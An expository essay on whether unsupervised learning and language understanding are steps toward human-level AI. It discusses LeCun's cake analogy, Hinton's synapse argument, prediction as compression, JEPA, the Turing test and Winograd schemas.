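# Unsupervised learning and language understanding as milestones toward human-level AI

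## What the two milestones are and why they were singled out

In the mid-2010s, computer programs matched people at naming the objects in photographs and came close at transcribing speech. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) then asked what such programs still could not do, and two abilities came up repeatedly. One was unsupervised learning, which means learning from raw data that people have not labeled with the right answers. The other was understanding language. Many researchers saw both as steps toward human-level AI, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Machines have since gained much of both abilities, so researchers can now examine what this progress revealed about how far away human-level AI is.

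### Human-level AI and two senses of "milestone"

"Human-level AI" has no single agreed meaning. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that can do human work no matter the cost from one that can do it as cheaply as a human worker. Only the second would replace many workers. The large surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 defined "high-level machine intelligence" strictly, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) used the same term for a less demanding standard, a system that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require.

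Another term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), overlaps with all of these. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests for it with ten groups of abilities taken from human intelligence testing, each worth ten points. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with all ten points for reading and writing and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of competing definitions, concludes that such a system fails this test because the test requires it to match people in every group of abilities. The same system could pass under a definition based on paid work. AI Impacts points out that, because skills are uneven, a machine at least as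 good as people at everything will probably be far better than them at many things.

"Milestone" is ambiguous too. An enabling milestone is an ability that a human-level system would need as a component, while a diagnostic milestone is an ability whose arrival is a sign that human-level AI is near or already present. When a house is being built, laying the foundations is an enabling milestone, because nobody can live there without them, but the builder may still run out of money before the house is finished. Lights in the windows every evening are a diagnostic milestone, because a passer-by can tell from them that people have moved in, even though the lights don't support the house.

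An AI doctor is a possible milestone of the diagnostic kind. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarizes an article that proposed several "canaries in a coal mine" for advanced AI, including a system that could truly replace a physician and a conversational system that could answer complex queries. The reasoning was that a doctor's job combines so many skills that a machine able to do all of it would have to be broadly capable.

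Cremer and Whittlestone use the word "canary" differently. In their method, experts list the milestones on the way to some event, draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible, and look for those with many outgoing arrows or those that must be reached before any later ones. Their examples of possible canaries include language understanding and learning from less data. Reaching a canary of this kind is a warning that further advances have become possible and more likely, but it doesn't show when the last of them will happen.

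Much of the argument about the two milestones depends on the difference between what a human-level system needs and what shows that a system is close to human level. Even if a human-level system must be able to learn without labels, a system that learns without labels may not be close to human level. Even a good diagnostic sign needs interpretation, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cautions decision-makers against treating indicators of AI progress as trip wires that automatically trigger a response.

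### Learning with and without labels

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers. During training, the network produces an output, and a procedure measures how far that output is from a target and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The kinds of learning differ mainly in where the target comes from.

Supervised learning needs a person to label every example. When a network is trained to classify photographs, it gives each possible category a score. If the photograph is labelled "dog", training pushes up the score for "dog".

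In self-supervised learning, a system predicts one part of the data from another part. For example, a network might be given "The dog buried its …" with the next word hidden. It assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training then raises the probability of the word that actually came next. Nobody has to label anything, because the answer is already in the data. The hidden part can also be a word in the middle of a sentence or the next frame of a video. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), an essay by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra, gives the example of filling the gaps in a sentence about one animal chasing another in the savanna. To do this, a system has to learn that lions chase wildebeest there, while cats chase mice in kitchens.

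A game score gives a third kind of signal. In reinforcement learning, the program tries moves, receives points or a win, and adjusts itself to make the moves that led to reward more frequent. Nobody tells the program which move was right, and it may have to play a very large number of games to find out.

Strictly, unsupervised learning is the wider family of methods that use no human-supplied labels. It includes self-supervised prediction, as well as methods such as sorting photographs by resemblance into groups that no one has named. People wrote the sentences and took the photographs in unlabelled data, but they did not produce them as answers for training a model.

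In practice, researchers used the two terms loosely to express the same hope, that machines would learn about the world by observing it. In 2016 LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called unsupervised learning the next frontier. A year later, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Ride a New Wave*, a feature in Communications of the ACM that quoted him, used the term "predictive learning". By 2021 he and Misra were calling "unsupervised" misleading, because a system that predicts hidden data gets far more feedback than one that learns from labels. In LeCun (2022), a set of lecture slides, he compares learning to a cake, as he often does, and labels the bulk of it "self-supervised".

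Developers combine these methods in two stages. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage, and is usually self-supervised. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error on data it has not seen before, so a lower loss means better predictions. Post-training then applies demonstrations, human preferences or rewards to shape how the model uses what it has learned.

### Language understanding and reading comprehension

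In AI research, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given text. In a typical example from *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (Manning, 2022), a system receives a short phone review and is asked how big the screen is. It answers "6.9-inch". Asked whether the phone has a 20x optical zoom, it answers "no", since the review lists a 5x zoom. The task appeals to researchers in large part because they can score thousands of such answers automatically.

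Language understanding is broader and harder to define. It includes following a conversation, noticing what a speaker left unsaid, and using knowledge of the world that a sentence does not supply. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave Communications of the ACM a well-known example: "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too small." People see at once that "it" is the suitcase. A program translating the sentence into French has to identify the suitcase too, because the French words for trophy and suitcase differ in gender and the pronoun must agree. This requires knowing that things go into suitcases and that a small container is the obstacle, since the grammar allows either reading. Hinton said in 2017 that neural networks could not handle this very well yet, but that they would once they were big enough to hold a lot of real-world knowledge.

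Whether correct answers amount to understanding is a separate dispute. Some linguists hold that a system trained only on text learns which words appear together, but not what they mean. Manning disagrees, because he treats meaning as a network of connections between a word and objects or other words, so that understanding comes in degrees. For example, someone who has held a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, grasps part of the word's meaning, while someone who has only read about its wail at weddings grasps a different part. On this view, a language model does learn meanings, though incomplete ones, and there is no single point at which it starts to understand language. That makes the milestone awkward to use as a signal, and researchers have mostly relied on results they can count instead.

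The measurable part may also be small. Hendrycks and colleagues give reading comprehension three of the hundred points in their test of general intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has put far more weight on real reading, because a machine capable of it could absorb everything people have written.

### How researchers keep score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. Developers are supposed to keep these items, called the test set, out of training, because a system that has already seen them could score well without having the ability being tested.

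For speech, the usual score is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the machine's transcript with a correct one and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where one word replaces another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where the machine has added a word. With N as the number of words actually spoken,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "the train to the coast leaves at nine every morning", which is ten words, and the machine writes "the train to coast leaves at five every single morning". It has dropped the second "the", replaced "nine" with "five" and added "single", so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30 percent. All three mistakes count equally, although only the wrong time would mislead a passenger. A low rate therefore shows accurate transcription but is weak evidence that the machine understood what the speaker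 meant.

A human baseline is the score of particular people on a benchmark, under stated conditions. "Human level" on a test means matching that score, so its meaning depends heavily on who took the test and how. Developers often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that process images and found that only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the test conditions.

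A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies the term when the gap between the first and fifth highest scores is no larger than chance variation would produce and the scores are near the apparent ceiling. If the top scores are close together but well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, and a new kind of system may still pull ahead. Human level is a different threshold. If people score 80 percent and three models score 84, 89 and 95, every model has passed the human baseline, but the benchmark still separates them.

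### The field from about 2015 to 2018

The successes that prompted all this were real and came quickly. On ImageNet, a benchmark that allows a program five guesses for each photograph, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015. A trained person's error rate was 5.1 percent. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) lists these figures and reports that transcription error on a standard set of recorded speech fell from about 24 percent for an older method in 2011 to about 8 percent by 2015.

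Nearly all of this progress depended on labelled data. The network that set it off, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, learned from more than a million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories. Unsupervised learning had come earlier. *Deep Learning for AI*, the Turing Award lecture by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, recounts how researchers in the 2000s got networks with many layers to work by training one layer at a time to reconstruct its own input, and only then adding a limited supply of labels. Better network components later made that first stage unnecessary for optimization, and with enough labelled pictures and fast graphics processors, supervised training worked on its own.

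The same three researchers, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), wrote in Nature in May 2015 that unsupervised learning had been "overshadowed by the successes of purely supervised learning". They expected it to become far more important in the longer term, because people and animals learn mostly by observing. They also expected large gains in language understanding within a few years. In the abstract of a November 2016 talk, which Payne (2016) posted in *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that all the systems behind the recent advances used inputs labelled by humans and lacked common sense. He told Communications of the ACM that until machines could learn by observation, "we will not go to the next level in AI."

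Programs were already learning useful representations of words from unlabelled text by predicting a word from its neighbours, and translation systems used these representations. But the representations were only components, and developers still trained the finished system on labelled examples of its task. AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go professional in 2016, learned a great deal by playing against itself, but it first learned from 30 million moves in recorded games.

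Opinions differed on how much remained to be solved. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and his organization planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority in 2016. But he also named unsupervised learning as a problem that might prove very difficult and slow the whole field down. In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, Darwiche (2017) objected to describing success at vision and speech as human-level intelligence. He reported a widespread intuition among scientists that methods without explicit models or sophisticated reasoning could not be enough to reproduce human-level intelligence.

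Unsupervised learning and language understanding were usually separate entries on these lists of missing abilities, but they turned out to be closely connected. Manning dates the change to 2018, when language processing became the first major success of very large-scale self-supervised learning. Networks trained almost entirely to predict missing words could, with modest further training, perform many language tasks.

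As of December 2026, developers pretrain the leading models by prediction on mostly unlabelled data and then post-train them, and the models read and write fluently. Researchers have moved on to other signs, and in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the milestones that came up most often were coding ability and demonstrations of autonomous research. It remains a question whether the two older milestones showed that human-level AI was approaching, or supplied parts that it would need while leaving the remaining distance unknown.

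## The argument that most learning must come from unlabelled data

Long before machines learned much from unlabelled data, researchers argued that a human-level system would have to learn most of what it knew that way. LeCun compared the amount of feedback in different kinds of training, Hinton compared the number of connections in a human brain with the length of a human life, and theorists of computation showed that predicting data is equivalent to compressing it. If these arguments are sound, learning without labels is an enabling milestone. Showing that it is also a diagnostic milestone requires connecting good prediction to general intelligence, which only the compression argument is meant to do.

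### LeCun's cake

LeCun introduced his cake comparison at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2016. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he called unsupervised learning the bulk of the cake, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. He based the proportions on a count of bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from about the same time, he credits reinforcement learning with a few bits per trial, supervised learning with 10 to 10,000 bits, and predicting video with millions. He argued that a machine can be larger when it has more information to predict.

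A label that picks one of a thousand categories carries about ten bits, because ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The labels on the million or so photographs used to train the 2012 ImageNet winner therefore carry somewhat more than ten million bits in total. If one video sample carries millions of bits, a handful of samples provides as much feedback as all those labels. A game of Go provides less feedback than a single label, because its result carries at most one bit and arrives only when the game ends.

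LeCun's slides add a caveat about the video figure: "But these are unreliable bits!" A person who labels a photograph picks out something that matters, but nobody has done this for a frame of video, and most of its bits describe grain, shadow and texture. In the extreme case of television static, every speck is new information, so a clip contains an enormous number of bits but no pattern to learn. The millions of bits are an upper limit on what a system could learn from a clip, and the true amount may be far lower.

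Reinforcement learning researchers objected that the cherry was too small. DeepMind staff answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, which Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed at the same conference a year later. Abbeel's example was a technique called Hindsight Experience Replay. If a robot tries to push a block to one spot but the block slides to another, the program treats the second spot as if it had been the goal, and so gets a useful signal from the failure. The number of bits a program gets from each trial therefore depends partly on how researchers design the training.

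### Hinton's synapse count

Hinton reached a similar conclusion from biology. Hinton (2016), in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, a copy of answers he had given on Reddit two years earlier, put the number of synapses in the brain at about 10^14 and the length of a life at about 10^9 seconds. Synapses are the connections between nerve cells, and learning changes their strengths. Dividing one number by the other gives

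10^14 synapses / 10^9 seconds = 10^5 synapses per second

A billion seconds is only about 32 years, but even a person who lived to 80 would have to set about 40,000 synapses every second. Hinton reasoned that only the senses, including the sense of the body's own position, supply that much information. Labels supply far less. If a parent named one object out of a thousand every second, day and night, the child would receive about ten bits per second, one ten-thousandth of the 100,000 needed over a billion seconds.

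The count assumes that each synapse needs its own piece of evidence, as a system of equations with a hundred unknowns needs a hundred equations. This may not be true of a brain, because genes could set many connections by a general rule, and many different settings might work equally well. Hinton suggested in the same answers that noise in nerve signals helps the brain cope with having thousands of times more parameters than experiences.

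Hinton later tested the assumption on a machine. In an interview in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), he estimated that a person's eyes fixate on something about ten billion times in a life, which leaves at least 10,000 synapses for each fixation. He then applied that ratio to MNIST, a set of 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, by training a network with roughly half a billion parameters, and it worked. A label that picks out one of ten digits carries about 3.3 bits, so all the labels together came to about 200,000 bits, or one bit for every 2,500 parameters. By the logic of the synapse count, that should have been far too little information to determine the parameters. Hinton's explanation was that such a network quickly stops making errors on its training images and then stops changing, though he added that it would be nice to understand why it finds real regularities.

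This result weakens the arithmetic more than the conclusion that most learning must come from unlabelled data. Telling ten digits apart takes little knowledge compared with what a person has to learn. The need for unlabelled data depends on how much there is to know about the world, and the number of synapses is a poor guide to that. The number does make it implausible that labels set a brain's connections one by one, but nobody has shown that connections have to be set that way.

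### Why prediction is compression

The link between prediction and compression has a firmer mathematical basis. Suppose a model reads a text of T words and, before seeing each one, gives a probability to every word that could come next. Write p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)) for the probability it gave to the word that actually appeared at position t, given the words before it. The model's cross-entropy on the text is

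cross-entropy = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where the sum runs over all T words. The quantity inside the sum, with its minus sign, measures surprise in bits. A word with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a word with probability 1/4 costs two, and a word the model had thought almost impossible costs a great many. The average over unseen text is the pretraining loss. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the formula is the same.)

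Two imaginary models process the sentence "Dogs bury their bones." The weak one uses only how common each word is, while the better one also uses the words that came before.

| Word | Weak model: probability | Bits | Better model: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| bury | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1/64 | 6 |
| their | 1/64 | 6 | 1/4 | 2 |
| bones | 1/4,096 | 12 | 1/2 | 1 |
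| Total | | 40 | | 19 |

The weak model has a cross-entropy of 10 bits per word and the better model 4.75. The first word takes the same number of bits under both models, because there is no context before it.

Each of these totals is also roughly the number of bits needed to send the sentence using that model and a method called arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first words, giving each a slice equal to its probability. "Dogs" gets a slice 1/1,024 wide. The sender then divides that slice among the possible second words, keeps the part belonging to "bury", and continues to the end of the sentence. With the better model, the final slice is 1/1,024 × 1/64 × 1/4 × 1/2 wide, which is 1/2^19. Writing down a number inside a slice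 that wide takes about 19 binary digits. The receiver runs the same model to get the same slices, then uses the number to recover the sentence. The better the predictions, the wider the final slice and the shorter the message. *tufazip* (He, 2026) notes that doubling the probability of the word that actually occurs saves exactly one bit.

Conversely, any compression program can serve as a predictor. If adding "bones" to a file makes the compressed version one bit longer, and adding "pianos" makes it twelve bits longer, the program has in effect assigned "bones" a probability 2^11, or 2,048, times that of "pianos".

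Delétang and colleagues used this to test Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 percent of their original size, compared with 58.5 percent for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for FLAC, a format designed for sound. Chinchilla had evidently learned ways of finding patterns that worked on images and sound as well as text.

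These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decode anything. If the model weren't counted, a program could achieve a tiny compressed size by containing the whole text. Llama 2, a model with seven billion adjustable numbers, compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of their original size, but when Delétang and colleagues counted the model, the total was about fourteen times the size of the original file. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains how to avoid sending a trained network. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them in the same way as the text is sent. The program tufazip, by He, does something similar but starts from a small pretrained network. It reduced the same billion bytes to 105.4 megabytes with everything included, and in September 2026 it ranked second on a compression benchmark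 more than twenty years old.

### From compression to causes

Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics so far. The more ambitious claim is that a system can compress data very well only by working out what produced them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give the example of Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. They also recount an illustration from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a model needs some grasp of who lied, and why, to predict the end of a detective story accurately.

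In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff gave this idea an exact form. His ideal predictor combines the forecasts of every possible prediction program and gives short programs more weight. A program q that takes ℓ(q) bits to write down gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so the probability S(x) that the ideal predictor assigns to data x is

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x)

Since this sum includes every program, it is at least as large as any single term in it. Taking logarithms gives

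−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

The left side is the ideal predictor's total surprise, and the right side is the surprise of any other predictor plus the length of its program. Suppose a physical law generates the data, and a program that predicts from that law takes 1,000 bits. The ideal predictor starts without the law, but its total surprise is at most 1,000 bits more than that program's, however long the data run on. Over billions of observations, that difference is almost nothing. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, built a theory of intelligence on this idea, and the Hutter Prize rewards people for compressing Wikipedia.

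Sutskever used compression to explain something that had long puzzled him. Developers train a model to predict text, but they want it to do other tasks, so why should the training help? In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he imagined two files. X is a mass of unlabelled data and Y is the data for the task. If C stands for compressed size, a good compressor should satisfy

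C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

Any saving comes from patterns that the two files share. For example, X might be a library of novels and Y a small set of film reviews, each marked favorable or unfavorable. A compressor that has learned from the novels how people use "dreary" needs fewer bits to encode the marks. An ideal compressor would find every shared pattern, so no other method could make better use of the unlabelled data. It would do this by finding the shortest program that produces the data, which no computer can do in general. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network approximates this search, because the network is a small computer and training looks for a good program to run on it.

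Sutskever acknowledged that unlabelled data may have nothing to do with the task, in which case even the ideal compressor would not help, and that the theory still involved a lot of hand-waving. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research to begin in 2026.

The weak point is the move from the ideal compressor to a real one. Solomonoff's guarantee covers a predictor that considers every program. Developers train particular networks on finite data, and these may predict well for other reasons. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Kepler with a stenographer who copies Brahe's tables in shorthand, which also shortens them but teaches nobody any astronomy. They conclude that a mental model of how things are connected makes compression possible, but that compression is not the same as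 understanding.

A model can also predict records of past events well without learning what caused them. If a farmer's diary lists when the rooster crowed and when the sun rose, a model can use one time to predict the other and so compress the diary considerably. It doesn't need to represent that the crowing has no effect on the sun.

In an experiment described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a model on the orbits of planets, and it predicted their paths accurately. They then tested whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics by having it predict the forces on the planets and searching for an equation that fitted its predictions. The equation they found made no physical sense. This mattered in practice, because models that did better on such tests also did better when the researchers adapted them to new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

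A defender of the compression argument could reply that the model hadn't compressed enough, since Newton's law describes many orbits more briefly than a collection of special rules does. That is probably true in the limit of compression. But it also means that low prediction error alone doesn't show whether a model has found the law or the special rules.

The second assumption is about what intelligence is. Hutter and Shane Legg, whose definition He quotes, describe it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Even a perfectly accurate predictor achieves no goals until something uses its predictions to choose actions. Compression may supply much of what an intelligent agent needs, but the equations above contain no goals or actions.

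### Predicting only what matters

LeCun had doubts about pure unsupervised learning well before he described the cake. In *Towards Human-Level AI*, undated slides whose latest results are from 2005, he listed both "purely unsupervised methods" and purely supervised ones among the methods that "will not take us there". He also proposed that an intelligent agent should predict only the part of the world relevant to its purposes.

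In a video of a boy throwing a ball past a tree, the path of the ball is predictable, and it matters to anyone trying to catch it. The leaves take up far more of the picture, but the movement of each one is neither predictable nor important. If a program must predict a single next frame and is scored on how close each pixel is to the real one, it will score best on average by producing the average of all the possible next frames, which is a blur.

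Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain why text avoids this difficulty. A vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every word its own probability instead of averaging the possibilities, whereas nobody can list all possible video frames. Text is also easier because the writer has already chosen which details to include. Someone who writes "the boy threw the ball past the tree" has left out details such as the tree's leaves.

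LeCun's proposed remedy is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which makes its predictions in an abstract space. One encoder network turns the start of the clip into a list of numbers that describes it, and another does the same for what follows. A third component predicts the second list from the first, using an extra variable for anything the start of the clip doesn't determine, such as whether the boy turns left or right. Since the program doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the encoders can omit the leaves.

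The encoders could also discard all the information in the clips. If both produced the same numbers for every clip, the predictions would be perfect but useless. Training therefore needs penalties that make the numbers differ from clip to clip and keep them from duplicating one another. It must also limit the extra variable, or the program could rely on that alone. Dawid and LeCun suggest stacking several of these systems, so that the lower ones predict the next moment in detail and the higher ones predict further ahead in less detail.

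The proposal undermines the original argument based on bit counts. Once a system discards most of the millions of bits in a clip, nobody knows how many useful bits remain, or whether they still outnumber the bits in labels by such a wide margin. This leaves a more modest argument, that unlabelled data are plentiful and contain regularities that nobody has time to label.

LeCun still thinks that abstract prediction is necessary. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in May 2025 that scaling up language models alone would never produce human-level AI. It cites V-JEPA 2, a video system from June 2025, as an example of his alternative. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) extends the design. But developers of the leading language models still pretrain them to predict the text itself, so it is still unclear whether a human-level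 system would need anything like a JEPA.

### Teaching, efficiency and experience

LeCun said that researchers had to solve unsupervised learning before they could think of reaching true AI. Mike Loukides agreed only in part, because he doubted that it is central to how people learn. In O'Reilly's *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?*, he pointed out that parents praise a baby's new words, that games of peekaboo are a kind of training, and that Go and chess champions have coaches. A toddler may need only half a dozen examples to tell cars from houses, but an adult says which is which. Loukides accepted that unsupervised learning might be a prerequisite for general intelligence, but he thought the larger task was to build machines that could carry ideas from one field to another and handle problems they had never seen.

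LeCun's supporters can reasonably reply that six labels are enough for the toddler only if the child can already pick out solid objects and notice which ones look alike. Dawid and LeCun hold that babies learn such things almost entirely by watching. The labels then attach names to categories that are largely in place. This reply doesn't answer Loukides's main point, though, because he and LeCun can agree that learning without labels comes first and still disagree about how much work remains afterwards.

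AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence raises a different problem. In He's summary, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. A language model that picks up a new task from three examples looks efficient, but its experience also includes more text than any person could read in a lifetime, which lowers its efficiency by this definition.

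Compression can partly account for learning speed. In Greene's scheme, sender and receiver train their networks as they go, so the length of the message is the sum of the prediction errors made during learning. Two networks may finish with the same loss, but the one that improved sooner will have produced the shorter message. This still measures only how fast a system learns to predict one body of data, which is narrower than the ability to acquire unfamiliar skills.

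Learning from human records may also limit what a system can achieve. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitating human data can make a system competent at a wide range of tasks but probably can't make it superhuman at many important ones, since undiscovered theorems and technologies aren't in the data. They suggest that a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and that people moved beyond such explanations only by testing their ideas against the world. They expect future systems to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable consequences such as exam results or the strength of a new material. Today, rewards often come from experts who judge an answer without seeing its results.

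Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The example is awkward for the cake analogy. A verdict of "valid" or "invalid" carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on all those proofs total no more than 12.5 megabytes, about an eighth of the space that tufazip needs for its Wikipedia file. The amount of information in a signal is evidently a poor measure of its importance.

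Silver and Sutton also concede that reinforcement learning, though it had already beaten people at Go, poker and StarCraft, worked only in closed settings with precisely defined rewards and didn't carry over to open-ended problems. They accept that training on human data gave systems their breadth. The agents they envisage would learn to predict the consequences of their own actions, which is also learning without labels, because the agent can check each prediction against what happens. They differ from LeCun's original argument mainly over where the data should come from. An agent that can act can find out things an observer can't, such as whether the sun still rises when the rooster is kept quiet.

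## The argument that understanding language requires general intelligence

The arguments for learning from unlabelled data mostly present it as something a human-level system would need. For language, researchers also made the bolder argument that a machine able to converse well on any subject would have to be generally intelligent, because people can talk about anything. That would make language understanding a diagnostic milestone. A separate argument, which has held up better so far, treats it as an enabling milestone because a machine that can read could learn from everything people have written.

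### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator questions a person and a machine, and each tries to come across as the human.

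Typing hides the players' looks and voices, but the interrogator can still raise almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. His imaginary player declines to write the sonnet and finds the checkmate. It takes about half a minute to do the sum and is off by 100. A program that could only play chess would fail as soon as the interrogator changed the subject. Because the questions can range so widely, passing the test looked like a sign of general intelligence.

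Turing claimed only that passing the test would count in a machine's favor. He accepted that a machine might think very differently from people and fail for that reason. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. That is a much lower standard than being indistinguishable from a person in a long conversation.

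### Problems that would solve all the others

By the late 1980s, researchers were calling a problem "AI-complete" if solving it would amount to solving AI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with "NP-complete", from the theory of computation. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly rewrite every other problem in NP as a case of it, which is called a reduction. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

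Stuart Shapiro devoted a section of a 1992 encyclopedia article on AI to AI-complete tasks, and computer vision and natural language understanding came to be among the usual candidates. Twenty years later, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy tried to make the idea exact. He defined a problem as AI-complete if people can solve it and an efficient procedure can convert every other AI problem into it. He concluded that the Turing test qualifies.

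A machine that can always pass for a person in typed conversation must handle any problem that fits into a typed question at least as well as people do. For example, an interrogator can type out a letter and ask whether its writer is angry. A machine that judges letters worse than people do will sooner or later reveal that it is a machine.

This reasoning assumes an interrogator who can ask anything and keep asking, so it doesn't apply to a machine that has only got through five minutes of small talk. It is also weaker for narrower language tasks such as translation. Someone could write a sentence that can't be translated correctly without solving a puzzle, as in Hinton's example of the trophy and the suitcase, but most sentences aren't like that, and a system could translate most text well without being able to solve many such puzzles. A more basic difficulty is that complexity theory proves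 things about formally stated problems, and most problems in AI have no formal statement. In practice, researchers have called a problem AI-complete when they judged it to be very hard.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test that would keep the Turing test's range of subjects but prevent bluffing. They disliked that a machine has to deceive to pass Turing's test, for example by inventing a height and parents. They also thought conversation made evasion too easy. In transcripts from the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test with five-minute conversations, they found many jokes, puns and clever asides but few direct answers.

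Their alternative uses pairs of sentences. One pair includes this version of the example that Hinton later used:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.*

Here "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", as in Hinton's version, "it" is the suitcase. A rigid object fits into a container only if

size of the object ≤ size of the space inside the container

In the sentence, the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because "it" is too big. A reader can work out what "it" refers to by imagining a change to each object. A smaller trophy would fit, so "it" can be the trophy. A smaller suitcase would make the problem worse, so "it" can't be the suitcase. In the other version, where "it" is too small, a bigger suitcase would solve the problem and a bigger trophy would not. People reason this way without noticing, but to do so they have to know that the trophy is meant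 to go inside the suitcase, that suitcases are hollow, that trophies don't squash, and that "because" introduces the obstacle.

The pairing also guards against tricks, because a program that always chose the first noun, or the noun that most often appears near "suitcase", would give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong. Levesque and his colleagues rejected sentences in which a single word gave the answer away. For example, if a sentence says that women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program needs only to have learned that pills are never pregnant. In a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus, they also changed the racecar to a delivery truck, because racecars are so strongly associated with speed. They called a good schema "Google-proof", meaning that searching a large body of text for word patterns would not help much.

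Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who gave the example of town councillors refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. Working out who "they" are in each version takes some knowledge of officials and protests. Other schemas draw on different knowledge, so a collection of them can sample a wide range of what people know about everyday life, and a computer can mark the answers.

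Levesque and colleagues argued that anything able to answer a series of these questions is behaving in a way people would take as a sign of thinking in a person. They considered, but did not defend, the stronger claim that it is almost certainly thinking in the full human sense. They expected success to require common-sense knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, most likely written in a formal language with procedures for reasoning about it, but said they would accept statistical methods if those worked better.

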